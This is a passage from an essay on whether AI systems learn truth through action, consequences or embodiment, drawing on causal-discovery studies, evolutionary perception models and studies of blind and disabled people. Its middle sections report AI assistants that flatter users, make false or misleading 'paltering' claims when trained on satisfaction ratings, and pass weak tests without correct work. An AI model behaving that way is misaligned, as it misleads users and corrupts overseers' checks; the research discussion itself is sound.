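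The experiment also tested an unusual kind of knowledge. A kitten has to learn what it will see when it moves its own legs, and it cannot learn that from another kitten's records. But someone who wants to know whether A causes B can learn it from an experiment that someone else performed.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran an experiment with a similar design on 306 adults, using a question about cause and effect. The participants had to find out which of four objects were "nexioms", the ones that turned on a virtual machine, and whether the machine needed all the nexioms at once or just one. A third of the participants, the explorers, chose their own tests. Another third, the watchers, each saw one explorer's tests and results. When the machine needed all the nexioms, 69 per cent of the explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45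 per cent of the watchers.

The watchers had seen exactly the same evidence as the explorers, and an ideal reasoner would have learned just as much by watching. Choosing the tests therefore helped people use the evidence, probably because they could test whatever idea they had in mind and stop when they were satisfied. This benefit depends on how human attention and reasoning work, and a machine may not share it.

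Planning a test is of little use without seeing its result. The remaining participants proposed tests but saw the outcomes of somebody else's, and only 12 per cent of them found the right objects when the machine needed all the nexioms. If they took these outcomes for the results of their own tests, they were learning from false data.

### What capable agents must know

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind link an agent's capability to its knowledge of how the world works. Richens and Everitt consider a decision-maker whose environment may change through interventions, such as a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible. They prove that a decision-maker that keeps its regret low across a large enough range of interventions, without retraining, must have learned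 an approximate causal model of the environment, with lower regret implying a more accurate model.

The switches illustrate the method of proof. A gambler bets on whether B will be on or off. Before each round, the organisers announce that they will force B off with probability *p* and otherwise force A on. If A causes B, the chance that B is on is 0.8 × (1 − *p*), so a good gambler bets on "on" until *p* reaches 0.375 and then changes to "off". If A doesn't cause B, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − *p*), and "off" is the better bet whenever *p* is above zero. Somebody who saw only the bets could work out how strongly A affects B from the value of *p* at which the gambler changes to "off". Richens and Everitt show that a similar procedure can almost always recover the whole causal structure that matters to the decision.

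The theorem shows that robust decision-makers must have causal models, but it leaves open whether systems that aren't agents can have them too. Similarly, every strong chess player knows how a knight moves, but someone who doesn't play chess can also know this.

Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't concern agency in the sense that matters here. To simplify the proof, they assume that the decision has no influence on the environment, as in the gambler's case, and they count classification and other prediction tasks as decisions. A weather forecaster that stayed accurate after somebody dammed a river or cleared a forest would satisfy the theorem's conditions by forecasting alone. The theorem also doesn't establish where the causal knowledge came from. Richens and Everitt warn that training on a simple reward may not be enough, because no agent can learn a causal model that its training data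 don't determine.

The second theorem does concern acting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals consisting of several steps, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault. Let *P* be the probability that a given action takes the world from one state to another, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Somebody who sees only what the agent does when set various goals can then calculate an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

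√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

When an action works half the time, and an agent succeeds only half as often as it could on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of the action's success rate is within 0.1 of the truth. If the agent does as well on goals of up to 10,001 steps, the estimate is within 0.01. An unreliable agent can therefore still need an accurate world model if its goals are long enough. An agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. Its choices can reveal which action is better, but not the exact probability of any outcome.

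Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents that could handle longer goals yielded more accurate world models, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. All the agents had learned from records of random actions, so they acquired their models without choosing which actions to try.

Under this theorem, an agent needs less causal knowledge than under the first. If two features of the world change at the same moment, an agent can plan successfully without knowing which drives the other, as long as nobody alters the mechanism. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't. These results don't show that the agent uses its model when it plans, and Richens and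 colleagues make no claim about what it knows in any deeper sense.

### Children against early chatbots

Whether today's AI systems can discover causes is a separate question from what capable agents must have learned. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argued that language models could not discover causes as small children do. They distinguished processes that seek the truth, such as perception and causal inference, from processes that pass on what others have said, whether or not it is true. They regarded language models as a technology of the second kind, like writing or libraries.

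One of the tests was to find a way to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot, which has a round base to trace; and a stove. Across problems like this, children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85 per cent of the time and adults 96 per cent. GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, GPT-3.5 Turbo 59 per cent, and an older model, text-davinci-003, 9 per cent. When the question was which object went best with a compass, GPT-4 did almost as well as the adults.

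Their other test used a virtual "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right blocks are on it. They made up the machine so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Four-year-olds experimented with it and worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's experiments in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and LaMDA, but the models could not work out how the machine operated. Causal reasoning was LaMDA's weakest area in *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), which suggested to the researchers that this kind of learning may require exploring the real world.

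The blicket result doesn't support that explanation very well. The models had a record of interventions that had been enough for the children, so they lacked the ability to draw the right conclusion from it. Perhaps only a history of exploring can produce that ability, but it could also come from a larger model or better training. The tool test already suggested the second possibility, since one system scored 9 per cent and GPT-4, two model generations later, came within ten points of the children.

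### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to experiment by studying records of experiments it had not run. They built small artificial worlds with five variables and a new set of causal links in each episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learning system saw only recordings of this and learned to predict the expert's next action.

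In these recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the researchers let the system act in worlds where E depended mainly on D and asked it to maximise E. It experimented, discovered the new link and used it, scoring close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert strategy than to several simpler ones, including strategies based on correlations. In another version with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination of five.

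The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model that had learned only to predict text. It had to change objects and observe the results to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples, it could apply this method to a property that had never been the right answer in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

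These results contradict the strong reading of Pearl's warning, since the systems learned, without acting during training, how to discover new causes. But the results do not show that a system can discover new causes without acting, because each system had to carry out experiments during the test. Lampinen and colleagues found that watching was no substitute at that stage. The recordings also came from an expert who already knew how to experiment, and the worlds were tiny. Lampinen and colleagues add that active learning is often more effective than passive learning in people, animals and machines.

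So a system can passively learn how to seek the truth, although it must act to use that skill. This is compatible with the claim that seeking the truth requires agency, if agency is defined by what a system does. It is a problem for the view that only a life of trial and error could produce an inquirer.

### How well models now choose their own experiments

Tests from 2025 and 2026 let language models choose what to try. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language models working on the blicket task tended to assume that any single blicket was enough to turn on the machine. Adults share this bias, but young children don't. The models may have picked it up from their training text, since adults wrote nearly all of it.

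Samiei and colleagues gave six models the same machine as their human participants. When the machine needed all the nexioms, GPT-5 found both the right objects and the right rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of the 51 people who had chosen their own tests. When it succeeded, GPT-5 used slightly fewer tests than people did, averaging about 10.4 against 11.2. The weakest model, DeepSeek's chat model, succeeded in one of 24 trials. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally fell short of the best people, but they chose those people for their perfect scores.

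The 2023 comparison with children is therefore out of date as a claim about what models can do. But GPT-5 was trained with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, so its success doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough.

Models do worse when there are more variables and experiments are limited. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave models a fixed budget of interventions and asked them to draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each drawing's score combined the share of drawn arrows that were right with the share of true arrows the model found. The best method paired PC, an older statistical algorithm, with a simple rule for choosing interventions.

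| Method | Score for arrows (per cent) |
| --- | --- |
| PC with a rule for choosing interventions | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7 |
| Random drawing | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 |

The language models drew too many arrows, while the algorithm drew few but was usually right about them. Giving the models statistical tools often made them abstain rather than choose more useful interventions. Deb and colleagues treat the results mainly as a check on the benchmark, because the networks had so many links that arrows drawn at random scored well. Neither language model is now among the strongest.

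In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), models did much better at inferring causes from well-chosen evidence than at gathering the evidence themselves, and 94.5 per cent of their mistakes came from the design of their experiments. Basic statistical tools improved the results a good deal. These models could often draw the right conclusion from good evidence, whereas models in 2023 had failed to do so from experiments that children had chosen well.

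Designing experiments includes knowing when one is unnecessary. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) shows models a block on a surface and asks whether a push will carry it past a mark. If the block would pass the mark whatever its possible mass, there is no need to weigh it, but weighing it may be necessary if the mark is farther away. Similarly, in Good's umbrella example, a forecast is useful only if it could change the decision. Half the problems needed no further test, so a model that never tested anything would get half the credit without understanding this. The paper therefore uses matched pairs of problems to see whether a model's choice changes when the evidence or the question does. Models often failed, although some of their mistakes came from misreading the picture or miscalculating.

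In *Explore, Then Commit* (2026), a language model proposes equations for an invented law of physics, and a separate program picks the next measurement, for instance where the proposed equations disagree most. Choosing measurements at random worked about as well in many cases, so in those cases a system could have learned nearly as much from random measurements chosen by someone else.

All these tests have to make sure a model isn't reciting something it has read. *CausaLab* (2026) does this by creating a new hidden structure for every episode. A model that finds the structure has discovered something new, at least within the simulation. But someone else has already chosen the simulation's variables, whereas real scientists also have to decide which variables to consider.

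The gap between how well models draw conclusions and how well they choose experiments gives some support to the view that they need more practice at acting. But the models in these tests could already act, and several chose their experiments poorly, which suggests that the ability to intervene is of little use to a system that doesn't know which interventions would be informative.

### Relying on other people's experiments

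Causal knowledge has to start with an intervention, an accident that has the same effect as one, or an assumption strong enough to replace one. A system can acquire that knowledge from interventions it didn't make. The theorems and experiments are all compatible with a predictor that never acts but has a good causal model, provided its data include enough records of what happened when somebody acted.

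Such a predictor depends on which experiments people have run. If the electrician forced only A and found B on half the time, a reader of her notebook cannot tell whether B causes A or a timer controls both.

Learning cause and effect from reports also depends on which results people have reported. Suppose that A doesn't cause B, and that a hundred laboratories each force A on twenty times. By chance, about six of them will find B on at least fourteen times. If only these six publish, a reader who takes their reports at face value will multiply the odds that A causes B by more than 600, and conclude that it does. A predictor that also modelled why laboratories publish might notice that the failures were missing, and LawZero's method of recording who said what would give it a chance to do so. A system that could run the experiment itself would see all of its results, including those that showed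 no effect.

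## Whether consequences teach a system what is true or what pays

Sutton wants AI systems to learn from the results of their actions, and Vervaeke wants those results to matter to the system's survival. Both expect consequences to correct a system's mistakes. The main objection to both views is that consequences correct only the mistakes that have bad results for the system, so it learns what benefits it, which may differ from what is true.

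### The frog and the salt

A frog lays its eggs in brackish pools, and they hatch only if the water is neither too fresh nor too salty. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, use this frog to explain a theory that they go on to criticise. Number the levels of salt from 1 to 11, and let the value of a pool at each level be

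0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0,

which is an example of a payoff list from their paper. Suppose the frog's senses are so simple that every pool looks either red or green.

One frog perceives quantity, so pools at salt levels 1 to 5 look red to it and pools at levels 6 to 11 look green. The green pools are worth 11 on average and the red ones 9.2, so knowing the colour hardly helps. Another frog perceives payoff, so pools at levels 4 to 8 look green to it and pools at either extreme look red. Its green pools are worth 17.6 on average and its red ones 4. This frog can't tell nearly fresh water from brine, because both look red, but it will leave more descendants than the first.

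Moving the first frog's boundary helps only a little. If the boundary falls between levels 3 and 4, the green pools are worth 12.5 on average, the highest average any single boundary gives. The frog is limited mainly by having only two colours. With eleven, it could tell every level apart and, if it knew what each was worth, always choose the best pool on offer. So the example shows that perceiving payoff is better than perceiving the level itself when perception is very limited.

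The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues draw a much broader conclusion. According to their interface theory, perception is like a computer's desktop. Two files can appear in the same folder while their data are far apart on the disk, and the display is useful because it hides this. They argue that even space and time may belong to the display and not to the world behind it.

Hoffman also co-wrote the theory's main mathematical argument, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), with Prakash, Stephens and colleagues. The paper compares two ways of choosing food. In its example, an animal has to choose between two sensations, such as two smells, and either could come from any of three foods.

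| Food | Share of all food | Value | Chance of the first smell | Chance of the second smell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out which food most probably produced each smell. The first smell probably comes from B (9 chances in 13) and the second from C (9 in 15). B is worth 4 and C is worth 3, so the animal picks the first smell. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the values of all three foods, weighted by their probabilities. The first smell is worth (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5, and the second is worth (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3)/15 = 6.6. This animal picks the second smell, mainly because there is a one-in-five chance that the second smell comes from A, which is worth 20.

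Prakash and colleagues' theorem extends the result to any number of sensations, *n*. Across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that the Fitness-only strategy drives the Truth strategy to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This minimum is a third for four sensations and 98 per cent for a hundred.

The losing strategy doesn't fully deserve the name "Truth", because it finds the most likely explanation and then acts as if it were certain. Someone who treated a 30 per cent chance of rain that way would always leave the umbrella at home, however bad it was to get wet. The winning animal uses all the probabilities, and it arrives at 6.6 only because it has them right. In this it resembles the agent in Good's theorem, and it needs the kind of information that LawZero's Predictor is supposed to provide. The theorem comparing the two strategies therefore shows that a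 single best guess is a poor basis for action, which is compatible with tracking the truth very closely.

Prakash and colleagues say that they gave both strategies these probabilities only to let them compete on equal terms. They doubt that perception involves inference about an objective world. Evolution could in effect do the averaging over many generations and leave the animal with only a liking for the second smell. That is possible, and some systems that learn from reward do store only how good each option is. But the theorem doesn't show that such an animal would beat one that had the probabilities and used them well.

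The fraction in the theorem is also a doubtful estimate of what happens in nature. The proof treats all pairings of the options that the two strategies rank highest as equally likely, and it allows payoffs to change abruptly between neighbouring states of the world. When similar pools have similar values and the senses are sharp, the value of the most likely state is a good estimate of the average value, so the two strategies will usually agree.

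### When the frog also has to eat

The frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. Suppose the food in a pool falls steadily from 20 units at level 1 to 0 at level 11. For the frog that perceives payoff for its eggs, green and red pools both contain 10 units of food on average, so its senses don't help it find a meal.

We can compare it with a frog that perceives only whether a pool is above level 3. Each frog chooses between two randomly picked pools, once to lay eggs and once to feed.

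| What the frog perceives | Average value for eggs | Average value for food | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the pool is good for eggs | 13.9 | 10.0 | 23.9 |
| Whether the salt is above level 3 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 24.4 |

The second frog is worse at laying eggs but does slightly better overall. Berke and colleagues argue that accurate perception will generally win in this way if perception must serve many different goals and stay the same when the goal changes. A stick, for example, looks the same to someone who wants firewood as to someone who wants a weapon.

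Berke and colleagues tested the argument by simulating evolution. Each run began with 1,000 agents that saw each of eleven quantities of a resource as one of two colours, assigned at random. An agent made 100 choices, always knowing which goal applied, and then reproduced in proportion to what it had earned. Each colour assignment had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing in the offspring. They counted perception as accurate if a single boundary separated the two colours. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of goals, and each run lasted 1,500 generations.

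| Number of possible goals | Runs in which accurate perception became the most common kind |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The program drew the two thousand goals at random, and many were nearly the same. Two goals were enough if they differed sharply. Accurate perception won every run when the two goals' payoffs overlapped by about a tenth, and still won 91 per cent of runs when they overlapped by half.

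"Accurate" is a low standard here, since an agent meets it by knowing only whether there is more or less of something. The result also depends on perception not changing with an agent's goals. If pools looked different to a frog when it was hungry, it could use one distortion for laying eggs and another for feeding. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about whether goals can change perception. They also accept that the interface theory might apply to a dung beetle, which may have only one use for its ball of dung.

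Whyte's theory of belief needed the same condition, because an agent's beliefs have a definite content only if it has many desires. The simulations suggest that training an AI system on one narrow reward may produce a picture of the world as crude as the beetle's, while training it on many different tasks should favour an accurate one. A general-purpose assistant uses the same knowledge to plan a journey, fix a program and check a contract, so accurate knowledge helps it with all three.

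But the frogs never have to report what they perceive. An assistant learns what to say as well as how the world is, and its training may reward what it says for only one thing, such as pleasing the reader. It could then have an accurate picture of the world but describe it inaccurately.

### What approval teaches

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models that predict their ratings sometimes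 preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

Liang and colleagues examined the effects of such training more closely in a shopping assistant. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each. In one version the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked the feature, and in the third the assistant had no information about the feature. The customer could see only the price. A separate model then recorded what the assistant claimed in its reply.

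Training for customer satisfaction greatly increased the assistant's false and unfounded claims and made its true ones less informative. Because the three versions were equally common, one can calculate how often the assistant's own information supported its claim that the cheapest product had the feature. The figure was 73 per cent before the training and 39 per cent afterwards. It would have been 33 per cent if the assistant had said yes to everyone. After the training, more than 80 per cent of its responses earned the highest satisfaction rating.

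The training also led the assistant to mislead customers with statements that were literally true, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. For example, an adviser might say that a fund has had strong returns but leave out that it is very risky. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch this. To estimate the harm, they scored each purchase from −1, for a product that lacked what the customer needed, to 1, for the cheapest suitable product. Before the training, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in this score, controlling for other kinds of misleading language. Afterwards the drop was 0.89, larger than for any other kind.

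Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against reading too much into results that seem to show the assistant learned to deceive people. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deceit, though the second toss doesn't depend on the first. He suggests testing for deceit by comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that don't.

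Liang and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this test. After training, the assistant said a missing feature was present about two-thirds of the time, but said a present feature was missing only 1.2 per cent of the time. Its false claims clearly leaned towards what pleased customers. However, an assistant that had only learned to say yes would produce much the same pattern without aiming to change anyone's beliefs. The figures show that the assistant's claims followed the reward, but not whether it had anything like an intention to mislead.

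An incentive that appears only in the prompt can have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues tested several older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant gives advice or recommends a product. When the prompt also asked the assistant to serve an institution with commercial interests, the models paltered more and made more claims without evidence. Telling them to reason before answering didn't reliably help, and it increased paltering. Another model judged the replies and agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But the raters hardly agreed with one another, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

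### Waiting until the television arrives

People who think that truth requires feedback can reply that approval is the wrong kind, because a customer who rates the assistant at the end of the conversation hasn't yet used the product. On this view, Liang and colleagues removed the feedback that comes from the world itself, so it is unsurprising that the assistant's statements no longer tracked the facts.

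*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested this reply by training shopping assistants on two kinds of rating. In one version, the customer rated the assistant right after the conversation. In the other, the customer chose a product, or chose to buy nothing, and found out whether it met their needs before rating the assistant. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome of the purchase. *Machine Bullshit* reused the models trained on immediate ratings, so its figures also reflect training on ratings from a model imitating a person.

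With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their purchases got worse. By the end, the average purchase scored below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and the quality of purchases rose together. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, and none of the three on offer had that resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said two of them did, while the one trained on delayed ratings said none did. The delayed ratings also improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, although the training had covered only shopping.

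The difference arises because talking lets the assistant raise a customer's hopes for a television but not change the television's resolution. Once the rating depends on the resolution, raising false hopes no longer improves the rating. So the reply is largely right about approval, at least in this small simulated market, and the experiment is good evidence that consequences can make a system more truthful.

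But the assistant learns from outcomes only about errors that change what the customer gets. It could say anything about a television that the customer was never going to buy without affecting the outcome. A lie can even improve the outcome. The researchers score a suitable purchase by dividing the lowest suitable price by the price paid. Suppose two televisions have 8K, one costing $400 and the other $500, and the customer prefers the look of the $500 one. If the assistant is honest, the customer buys that one and the purchase scores 400/500, or 0.8. If the assistant falsely says that the $500 one lacks 8K, the customer buys the $400 one and the purchase scores 1.

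Errors that are harmless or useful also go uncorrected in nature. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and is more likely to survive because of it. It also cites Adrienne Prettyman's work on real inaccuracies in human vision that help people tell things apart.

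As with the delivery robot whose battery gauge reads too low, accurate perception combined with a more cautious rule would protect the prey animal just as well as underestimating distances. Accuracy could become the better option if the animal uses the same sense for a second purpose. If it also sees a nine-foot stream as six feet wide, it will jump short and fall in. Berke and colleagues' argument therefore applies to the natural world as well as to their simulations, but it gives the animal a reason to judge distances accurately only where it uses them for more than one purpose.

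This difficulty is greater for the claim that seeking the truth requires a body. Physical injury gives a robot feedback that persuasion cannot alter, as when it misjudges a staircase and falls, but few false statements injure the speaker. A robot doctor that recommends the wrong medicine suffers no damage and loses no power. If its owners punish it for the mistake, the feedback again depends on what other people notice, and it may be easier for the robot to win a patient's approval than to cure the patient.

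### Checks that persuasion cannot change

How closely a check fits the truth matters more than whether a system learns from approval or from outcomes. A check is exact if it passes all and only the correct answers. It is corruptible if a system can pass it without being correct, by influencing the checker or exploiting something the checker misses. A customer's rating is highly corruptible. A proof checker such as Lean is exact because it accepts a step only if the step follows from the rules. Bengio and colleagues rely on much the same distinction when they let their Predictor treat proven statements and the outputs of executed programs as facts.

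When a check is exact, the rewarded answers are the true ones, so the objection from evolution no longer applies. But a check is exact only for what it tests. A proof checker doesn't test whether someone translated the theorem into formal language correctly, so a model could earn its reward with a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

Running a program shows exactly what it does with one input, but not what it does with others. Suppose a developer asks for a function that identifies leap years and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that calls every multiple of four a leap year passes all three tests but gets 1900 wrong. A function that only stores the three expected answers also passes. If a model is rewarded only for passing these tests, it gets the same reward whether or not its function handles 1900 correctly. The developer can add 1900 to the tests, but most programs have too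 many possible inputs to test them all.

Checking someone's answer may also miss how they reached it. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) built SeekBench to examine the steps an agent takes before it answers. They studied agents that answer questions by searching for documents, all based on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Four were trained for the task with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they ran the original model on its own and with a few worked examples in its prompt. Experts labelled 190 search records, and GPT-4.1-mini then applied the same scheme to 28,493 more.

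Reinforcement learning improved the answers. The original model scored 33.5 per cent on a measure of how well an answer's words match the correct ones, and the four trained agents scored between 36.0 and 39.8. But the model with worked examples did best at basing its reasoning on what it had found, even though the documents fully supported only 27 per cent of its reasoning steps. One trained agent, asked to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother*, found a document naming Jack Dee but ignored it. It searched again while trying to work out which series the question referred to, and finally answered "Jack Dee", which would get full credit from anyone marking only the answer.

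The measure of support is strict, which accounts for some of the low scores. Every factual claim in a step must match a passage the agent has retrieved, and a step that only makes a plan counts as unsupported. An agent that writes down more of its plans will therefore score worse, even if the plans are sensible.

Reinforcement learning also made the agents less likely to answer without good evidence, an improvement that the answer scores don't measure. The original model answered without ever finding good evidence in 63.1 per cent of cases, compared with 35.3 per cent for the trained agents. The trained agents became somewhat too cautious, failing to answer despite having good evidence in 8.5 per cent of cases, up from 3.0 per cent. But waiting for evidence was usually worthwhile, since their answers were right 31.6 per cent of the time when they had good evidence and only 8.4 per cent when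 they had none.

An agent's answer score can also understate how well it searches. Shao and colleagues had one agent answer from evidence that another had collected, without searching again. When Search-R1, one of the trained agents, answered from the original model's evidence, the answer score rose by 3.5 points. The original model had evidently found useful documents but used them poorly.

These results fit the idea that a system learns whatever the check depends on. Finding better evidence made a correct answer more likely, so the agents had a reason to keep looking, which is a modest form of truth-seeking. They had much less reason to state accurately how the evidence supported their answers, because they got the same reward whether or not they did.

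Developers could change this during training by comparing an agent's report with the record of what it did and rewarding the agent when the two match. This would make the check on honesty much more exact, but only for events in the record.

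## Whether a body adds anything that a software agent lacks

A search agent that learns from graded answers gets a lower score if it names the wrong winner of a television show, but its mistakes never harm it. People who argue that seeking the truth requires a body think a score is the wrong kind of feedback, because only a creature that can be harmed by its mistakes has its own reason to care about them.

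A body might help a system find out what is true, or it might make the system care. There is a good deal of evidence about the first possibility, from people who lack some of the usual bodily experience and from models that have none, but much less about the second.

### Learning about colour without seeing it

Psychologists at Johns Hopkins University found that blind adults understand colour much as sighted adults do, as Rosen reports in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*. The blind adults were less likely to say that a banana is yellow, but both groups expected two bananas to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Both groups also made the same judgements about objects they had never come across. These findings are nearly the reverse of John Locke's view that people born blind could learn isolated facts about colour, such as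 that marigolds are yellow, but could not understand colour.

Blind people also know a lot about words for light. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) compared how 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people understand verbs of seeing, touching, shining and sounding. The blind participants distinguished light verbs by how bright the light is and whether it comes and goes, as with "sparkle" and "flash".

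People born blind have gaps in their knowledge of appearance, however. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people tasks such as ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed fairly well about everything except colour. They also had smaller disagreements. Blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025).

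Blind people had trouble with colour, even though sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people mainly remembered what others had told them, they should have known colour best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can work out that it has fur and wings, but knowing that a cardinal is a songbird isn't enough to work out that it is red.

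Later studies also found that blind and sighted people differ in the details, especially about animals. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted participants judged how alike pairs of things were, such as a crow and a dove. The two groups agreed least about birds, which the blind participants tended to rate as more alike than the sighted participants did. Nobody knows yet whether blind and sighted bird experts would agree more closely.

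So a person can learn most of what there is to know about visible things without seeing them, if someone else has seen them. A blind person relies on sighted people for this knowledge, much as a reader of the electrician's notebook relies on her tests of the switches.

### Children who can barely move

Spinal muscular atrophy is a better test than blindness of whether learning requires a body that moves, because blind children still crawl, reach for things and bump into furniture. It is an inherited disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles. Children with type I never sit unaided, and most used to die before they were two. Those with type II can sit but never walk, and those with type III learn to walk.

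In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues published a study comparing 96 patients with spinal muscular atrophy, aged 6 to 18, with 45 unaffected siblings and 59 other healthy children. Of the patients, 18 had type I and 58 had type II. According to the review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (2019), the patients had normal intelligence, with no differences between the types. The adolescent patients scored higher than the healthy comparison group, perhaps because they had developed ways to compensate for their disability.

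The most severely affected children were largely missing, though. Of the 261 patients in the original sample, 128 had died, most of them with type I, and some of the children classified as type I were close to type II. A newer review, *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (2026), also found that intelligence was generally normal in types II and III, but working memory and processing speed were often weaker. One study in the review linked processing speed to the degree of motor impairment. Standard tests of processing speed require quick pencil work, so weak hands may explain part of that link. Other reports describe cognitive impairment in type I, including two cases in *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (2024).

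These studies are good evidence that a child can develop normal intelligence with very little movement, but not that a child can do so without acting. Even a child who cannot lift a cup can choose where to look, ask questions and tell other people what to fetch.

Defenders of the strict body claim can accept all this, because they think a body matters for its needs. A child with spinal muscular atrophy gets hungry and, in severe cases, struggles to breathe, so she has at least as much at stake as other children. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models lack this kind of stake. In their view, an autonomous agent is the product of its own activity and generates its own norms and goals. They call a language model a "library-that-talks", which meets neither condition and isn't even directly affected by its own activity.

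Blind people and children with spinal muscular atrophy easily meet these conditions. Their abilities refute the claim that seeking the truth requires eyes or strong limbs, but not the claim that it requires bodily needs. No study of people could refute the second claim, because every participant is alive and so has such needs.

### What text leaves out

Language models have no bodily needs, so they are a better test. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people on about 4,400 words. Thousands of people had rated the words on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct connection with sensing or moving. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with different parts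 of the body.

The researchers then tested whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings matched each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no sign that the model did worse.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not tied to sensing or moving | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
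| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models did clearly worse on sensing and movement than on other things. But GPT-4, which has no body, did well on most of the sensory scales. It was trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, was largest on scales closely related to vision. Gemini's advantage over PaLM showed a similar but weaker pattern. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so the images may not explain all of its advantage.

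Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be weak on movement because people write less about it than about sights and sounds, or because knowledge of movement depends more on moving. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested whether human ratings could supply what was missing. They trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words on eleven sensory and motor scales. Then they used the model's ratings of other words to work out which words it treated as similar, and compared the result with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.19 before the training and 0.72 after it.

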